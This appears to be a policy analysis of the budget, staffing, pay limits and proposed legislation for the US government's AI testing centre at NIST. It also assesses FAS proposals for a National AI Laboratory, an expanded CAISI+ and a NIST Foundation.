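A statute gives a programme little protection in a budget fight, as NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership shows. The partnership, which advises small manufacturers, has been in federal law for decades. It received $175 million in both 2025 and 2026, but Trump requested nothing for it for 2027, according to Gates and Szakal. The House committee restored the full $175 million. The partnership's centres in every state probably did more to persuade members of Congress than its legal status did. An AI testing centre with two offices,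 in Maryland and near San Francisco, does not have that kind of constituency.

### The comparison with Britain

In late 2024 the Center for AI Policy noted that the United States had announced less funding for its institute than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore had for theirs. Britain is the most useful comparison because its institute does similar work and had tested models jointly with the American one.

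The British government announced £100 million in April 2023, then worth about $125 million, for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. This was start-up money rather than an annual budget, and it had to cover building a research organisation from nothing. The American institute could draw on the rest of NIST, including colleagues paid from the agency's other AI funds. The two sums are therefore not directly comparable. But even spread over five years, the British money would have come to about $25 million a year, two and a half times the American ceiling.

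Britain also created its institute without an act of Parliament, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A testing body can evidently be well funded without a statute if the government in power supports it. The American institute's small budget was probably a more immediate problem than its lack of a statute.

### Objections to a permanent institute

Lutnick's complaint about censorship and regulation bluntly expresses a common worry that voluntary standards turn into rules no legislature has voted for. Supporters reply that NIST has no regulatory power, and S. 3952 states that it gives the NIST director no new enforcement authority. This only partly answers the objection, because government buyers, insurers, courts and state legislators can all start to expect compliance with a NIST guideline, and a company may then have little choice. Large developers don't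 seem very worried, since Anthropic and a major technology trade association have both supported the institute, but a small company with no compliance department has more reason to worry.

The objection that the centre duplicates other agencies' work is stronger than it was in 2024. The Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and now the National Security Agency all have some part in evaluating AI, and the National Taxpayers Union warns that this capacity is growing faster than the framework for governing it. A good authorization law could help by setting out which agency does what. S. 3952 does this for the joint testbeds, but it would also have the centre look into fraud, semiconductor supply chains and job training, which other agencies already cover. A shorter list of tasks would be easier to defend and fund.

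The cost, $20 million a year, would be about 1% of NIST's total budget for 2026. But Trump's request for 2027 adds $17 million for the centre while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by $114.7 million, so the money for more AI testing would come from other kinds of measurement science. In April 2026 a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked House appropriators to increase funding for both NIST and the centre, which would avoid this trade-off. FAS did not sign this time. The House committee's bill, reported the following month, gives the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than Trump had requested.

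## Staff, pay and the proposed National AI Laboratory

A bigger budget helps the centre only if it can hire people. In March 2026 it had just 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. They were responsible for all of the centre's tasks under the AI Action Plan, and other agencies, including the intelligence services, were increasingly asking them for help.

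A year earlier the institute had looked likely to lose much of its staff. In February 2025 reporters learned of a plan to dismiss about 500 probationary employees (recent hires with weaker job protection) at NIST, including some at the institute. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), the group's director pointed out that most of NIST's experts on catastrophic AI risks had recently left the private sector. A cut aimed at new staff would therefore hit them especially hard.

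He was responding to press reports of a plan, so the figure of 500 refers to proposed job cuts rather than actual ones. The institute still had staff afterwards, since it published its DeepSeek evaluation that September and had a technical team the following spring. But the later headcount doesn't show how many of the original recruits left.

The centre has since had trouble keeping a director. The Commerce Department hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, ABC News reported. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took on the job as well (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October, The Information reported that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (relayed by Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).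 If the headcount hasn't changed much, that is at least a tenth of the staff.

### What the government can pay

The Federation of American Scientists made pay central to its February 2026 memo, which is listed under Stephenson's name. It wrote that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to the vast majority of government workers, and that senior researchers earn five times the cap or more.

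FAS didn't give the cap in dollars. It most likely meant the top salary on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal staff below executive level. Mahmood puts that salary at $195,200 for 2025, which would make the new PhD's package about $390,000 and the senior researcher's at least $976,000.

The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because it sets total compensation at a company against salary alone in government. With bonuses and awards, a federal employee on that scale could receive up to $250,600 in 2025. The new PhD gets about 1.6 times that limit and the senior researcher about 3.9 times, which is still a very large difference. A recruit from an AI company may also have to sell shares in it to satisfy conflict-of-interest rules.

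Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank on innovation policy, however, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that NIST was a viable home for a team of frontier AI experts, partly because it had flexible hiring powers and high pay compared with other agencies (Fist 2025).

Stephenson was right about the hiring powers. Executive Gov (2019) reported that NIST could hire directly for senior scientific and engineering posts, bypassing some of the usual rules on which candidates to prefer. The government's personnel office has also allowed agencies to hire directly for technical AI jobs until 2028. But as Mahmood argues, these powers make it easier to choose between candidates, and attracting good ones is the harder problem.

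NIST has less freedom on pay. In 2022 Congress let it appoint up to 15 "critical technical experts" outside the normal rules and pay them up to the Vice President's official salary rate, under Title 15 of the U.S. Code. That limit is above the ordinary salary cap but well below what FAS thinks a new PhD can earn. The 15 positions must cover the whole agency, and the power expires on 9 August 2027.

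Fifteen better-paid experts would make a real difference to a centre of 20 to 30 people, if NIST gave it all 15 positions. They would matter much less in an organisation of several hundred, so FAS's argument about federal pay depends on how large a testing body the country needs.

A new pay scale would not fix every cause of NIST's recruitment difficulties. In its NIST Foundation memo, the Federation of American Scientists cited a 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which also blamed a gender-imbalanced culture and poor handovers when people left.

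### How an FFRDC works

FAS proposes employing the experts outside the civil service, in a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). An FFRDC is a laboratory that a federal agency pays for and an outside organisation runs under a long-term agreement. The staff work for that organisation, so federal hiring rules and salary scales don't apply to them.

The best-known example is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA. In 2011 the National Academies recommended that NASA begin a mission to bring samples back from Mars. NASA decided to send a new rover, later named Perseverance, and had the laboratory build and operate it. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists think this division of labour works best, with the agency deciding what it wants to find out and the laboratory deciding how.

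The Energy and Defense departments have more than two dozen FFRDCs between them. Commerce has one, the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which the nonprofit MITRE operates for NIST.

FAS thinks the freedom to publish and choose their own questions would also attract researchers. Many senior people in industry have neither, and some have looked for university jobs at drastically lower salaries. This account of academics' motives is plausible, but the offer became less convincing after the administration reportedly halted the centre's own reports on leading models. A contractor's employees would be less directly under the White House than the centre's staff are, but Commerce would still commission and pay for their work and could presumably impose the same restriction.

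### The laboratory FAS proposed

The National AI Laboratory (NAIL) would supply the expertise in evaluation, standards, security and export controls that FAS thought Commerce lacked. FAS wanted the lab to combine long-term research with quick responses to urgent problems. Some of its staff would need security clearances.

NAIL could run its experiments on existing models, and the Federation of American Scientists expected the computing for these experiments to cost millions of dollars a year. NAIL would not build frontier models, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

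CAISI would stay inside NIST, coordinate standards and technical policy across the government, and oversee NAIL. FAS also wanted the two bodies to exchange information and perhaps staff.

The smaller of the memo's two options is a prototype called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge (TACK), with dozens of researchers and support staff and a budget of a few tens of millions of dollars a year. FAS compared the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Defense Department with about 700 staff and $130 million a year.

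### Could $130 million pay for the talent?

A budget of $130 million for 700 employees comes to about $186,000 each, which has to cover offices, computing and administration as well as pay. A civil servant at the top of the General Schedule can earn more than that in salary alone. A laboratory with this budget and staff could not offer most of its researchers anything close to the industry pay that FAS describes.

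Paying higher salaries would mean NAIL could employ fewer people. If it spent its entire $130 million on researchers at $390,400 each, twice the 2025 pay cap, it could hire 333 of them and would have no money left for computers. At five times the cap, it could hire 133.

The Software Engineering Institute is also a poor guide to the cost of testing AI. CAISI has a budget of at most $10 million and 20 to 30 employees, or no more than $333,000 to $500,000 per employee. At that rate, a staff of 700 would cost $233–350 million a year. Mahmood says CAISI has few employees for its budget because computing is expensive.

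The prototype looks more realistic. FAS didn't give exact figures, but if TACK had $30 million for 50 people, for example, and spent $5 million on computing, it would have $500,000 left per person, enough to pay some researchers twice the federal cap. FAS acknowledged that TACK couldn't do everything Commerce needs, but a small laboratory that pays well is probably a better start than a large one that pays civil service wages.

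### The legal steps, and how long they take

Federal procurement rules set several conditions for a new FFRDC. Commerce would have to:

- show that existing sources cannot effectively meet its need
- have enough expertise inside the government to judge the laboratory's work objectively
- provide reasonably continuous support, which probably means money from Congress every year
- find an operator that is free from organisational conflicts of interest and will act in the public interest
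- publish at least three notices over 90 days and invite comments
- put the plan through a review by the White House budget office
- sign an agreement with the operator for no more than five years, which it can renew.

On the first condition, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argued that existing laboratories focus on other work. The Software Engineering Institute works on defence, MITRE's centre on cybersecurity, and Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mostly use AI to help with scientific discovery. This is a reasonable answer, but a sceptical reviewer could ask why Commerce shouldn't simply expand its contract with MITRE. FAS noted that Commerce would need to separate the two laboratories' work clearly.

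The process is slow. The government took about 17 months to set up the contract for the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, from its first notice on 22 April 2013 to the award to MITRE on 24 September 2014. If Commerce published a first notice for NAIL in December 2026, the same pace would produce a contract in about May 2028, eight months before the next president takes office. After winning the contract, the operator would still have to recruit.

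FAS wanted Commerce to establish the laboratory within two years of the memo, by February 2028. At MITRE's pace of seventeen months, the first notice would have had to appear by September 2026. About the same amount of time has passed since the Trump administration published the AI Action Plan. The models NAIL's founders had in mind would be long out of date by the time it opened.

### Who would check the laboratory's work

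FAS addressed the need for government expertise in a single sentence, which named CAISI as the source. That was optimistic in February 2026, and it is more optimistic now that the centre has no permanent director and may be losing three senior officials.

The plan is also somewhat circular. FAS wants a laboratory because CAISI can't recruit enough experts, but Commerce needs enough experts before it can sponsor the laboratory. Reviewing research takes fewer people than doing it, so a team of 25 could plausibly oversee TACK, but it would struggle to oversee an organisation of 700. FAS also wanted to expand CAISI, and by this reasoning that should happen before the laboratory is set up.

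Closer supervision also has drawbacks. After concerns about how the Energy Department managed its laboratories, the department increased oversight, and critics then complained of micromanagement and lost flexibility. The Federation of American Scientists also acknowledged past worries that FFRDCs drift beyond their original purpose and that agencies renew contracts without properly considering the alternatives. NAIL's brief would be broad from the start, ranging from basic research to export controls, purchasing rules and workforce training.

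Choosing an operator could also be awkward. FAS suggested that many universities and nonprofits have the right expertise, including nonprofits that specialise in measuring AI. But some of the best candidates are likely to have research funding, contracts or access agreements from the companies whose models they would test. If Commerce required an operator to give these up, it would have fewer candidates.

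### CAISI+ and the NIST Foundation

Two other proposals published by FAS, neither of them Stephenson's, try to solve the same problem without a new laboratory.

| | NAIL | CAISI+ | NIST Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | An outside contractor | The Commerce Department | An independent nonprofit board |
| Staff | Dozens, or about 700 on the larger model | 80–150 technical staff | No set number |
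| Annual cost | A few tens of millions of dollars, or about $130 million | $67–155 million | Depends on donations |
| Pay | Outside civil service rules | Federal pay, with special hiring powers and bonuses | Can fund fellowships outside federal pay scales |

CAISI+ would be a much larger version of the existing centre. It would test advanced models, warn the president and the National Security Council of urgent threats, and fund research on keeping AI under control. Setting it up would cost another $155–275 million, according to *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the fellow's memo by the think tank IAPS.

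Much of the expense comes from the secure computing facility that the fellow wanted for hosting companies' models. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. But the fellow cited researchers who think no existing data centre or AI company is secure enough, so the government would have to do new research before it could finish the building. FAS's plan for NAIL includes money for chips or cloud computing but no facility like this.

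The CAISI+ budget works out at roughly $840,000 to $1 million per technical employee, including computing and support staff, which is a more believable sum for testing frontier models than the Software Engineering Institute's $186,000. However, CAISI+ would still pay federal salaries, so it would not be legally free to pay researchers well even though it would have the money. In the Federation of American Scientists memo, Stephenson suggests direct hiring, senior technical pay scales and retention bonuses, but claims only that these "may help" the centre compete. The full-size NAIL would be free to pay researchers well but probably couldn't afford to.

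The NIST Foundation would raise private money for NIST's work without changing the agency's structure. FAS modelled it on the CDC Foundation, a charity that Congress authorized in 1992 to support the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The CDC Foundation has raised $2.2 billion since 1995. The NIST Foundation could pay for technical fellowships, fast evaluations of new models, and prizes for better tests.

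The foundation's main weakness is that donors could try to influence its work. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described allegations that the National Football League tried to influence who would carry out a brain injury study it was funding through a similar foundation. It also described criticism of Coca-Cola's gifts to the CDC Foundation for research on obesity and diet. FAS therefore wanted to ban anonymous donations, make donors disclose their interests and keep them out of project decisions.

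These rules would stop a donor from choosing the researchers, but would do less about one who stops giving after an unwelcome result. As evidence that philanthropists would contribute, FAS named Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, among the large funders of AI work. Google is one of the companies whose models the centre tests, so the foundation would face this problem from the start.

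In 2026 FAS concluded that a foundation could not provide the sustained technical capacity Commerce needs, and recommended one in addition to CAISI and NAIL. Still, a foundation that paid for 20 fellows would nearly double CAISI's staff.

### What Commerce and Congress have done

Commerce has given no public sign of starting work on NAIL, and it would have to publish notices if it did. In March 2026 it opened a National AI Center in San Francisco, which has a similar name but a different purpose. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *Commerce Department Expands National AI Center's Role* that the department created the center to promote exports of American AI and later expanded its role to include connecting AI companies with federal agencies.

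Neither of the main bills on the centre would create a laboratory or a foundation. Fist told the House subcommittee in April 2025 that its parent committee had produced bipartisan legislation for a NIST Foundation, but FAS still described the foundation as a proposal in February 2026.

Congress has shown more interest in ideas that resemble CAISI+. House bill H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would let the centre run classified evaluations and send assessments directly to the National Security Council. It would also let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the centre out of NIST or make it a separate agency within the department. But the bill's $20 million a year is less than a third of the lowest estimate for CAISI+. Under the June 2026 text, the centre's legal status would also lapse five years after the bill became law unless Congress renewed it.

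H.R. 9363 would let the centre hire up to 15 critical technical experts of its own, with the same pay limit, the Vice President's rate. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap of 15, then withdrew it because he didn't yet know the right number, Roll Call reported. NIST's existing power to hire such experts expires in August 2027, and the Senate bill, S. 3952, would extend it to 2035. The larger House draft would also let the centre pay experts above the usual limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its $100 million a year is the only funding figure in the three bills within the range for CAISI+.
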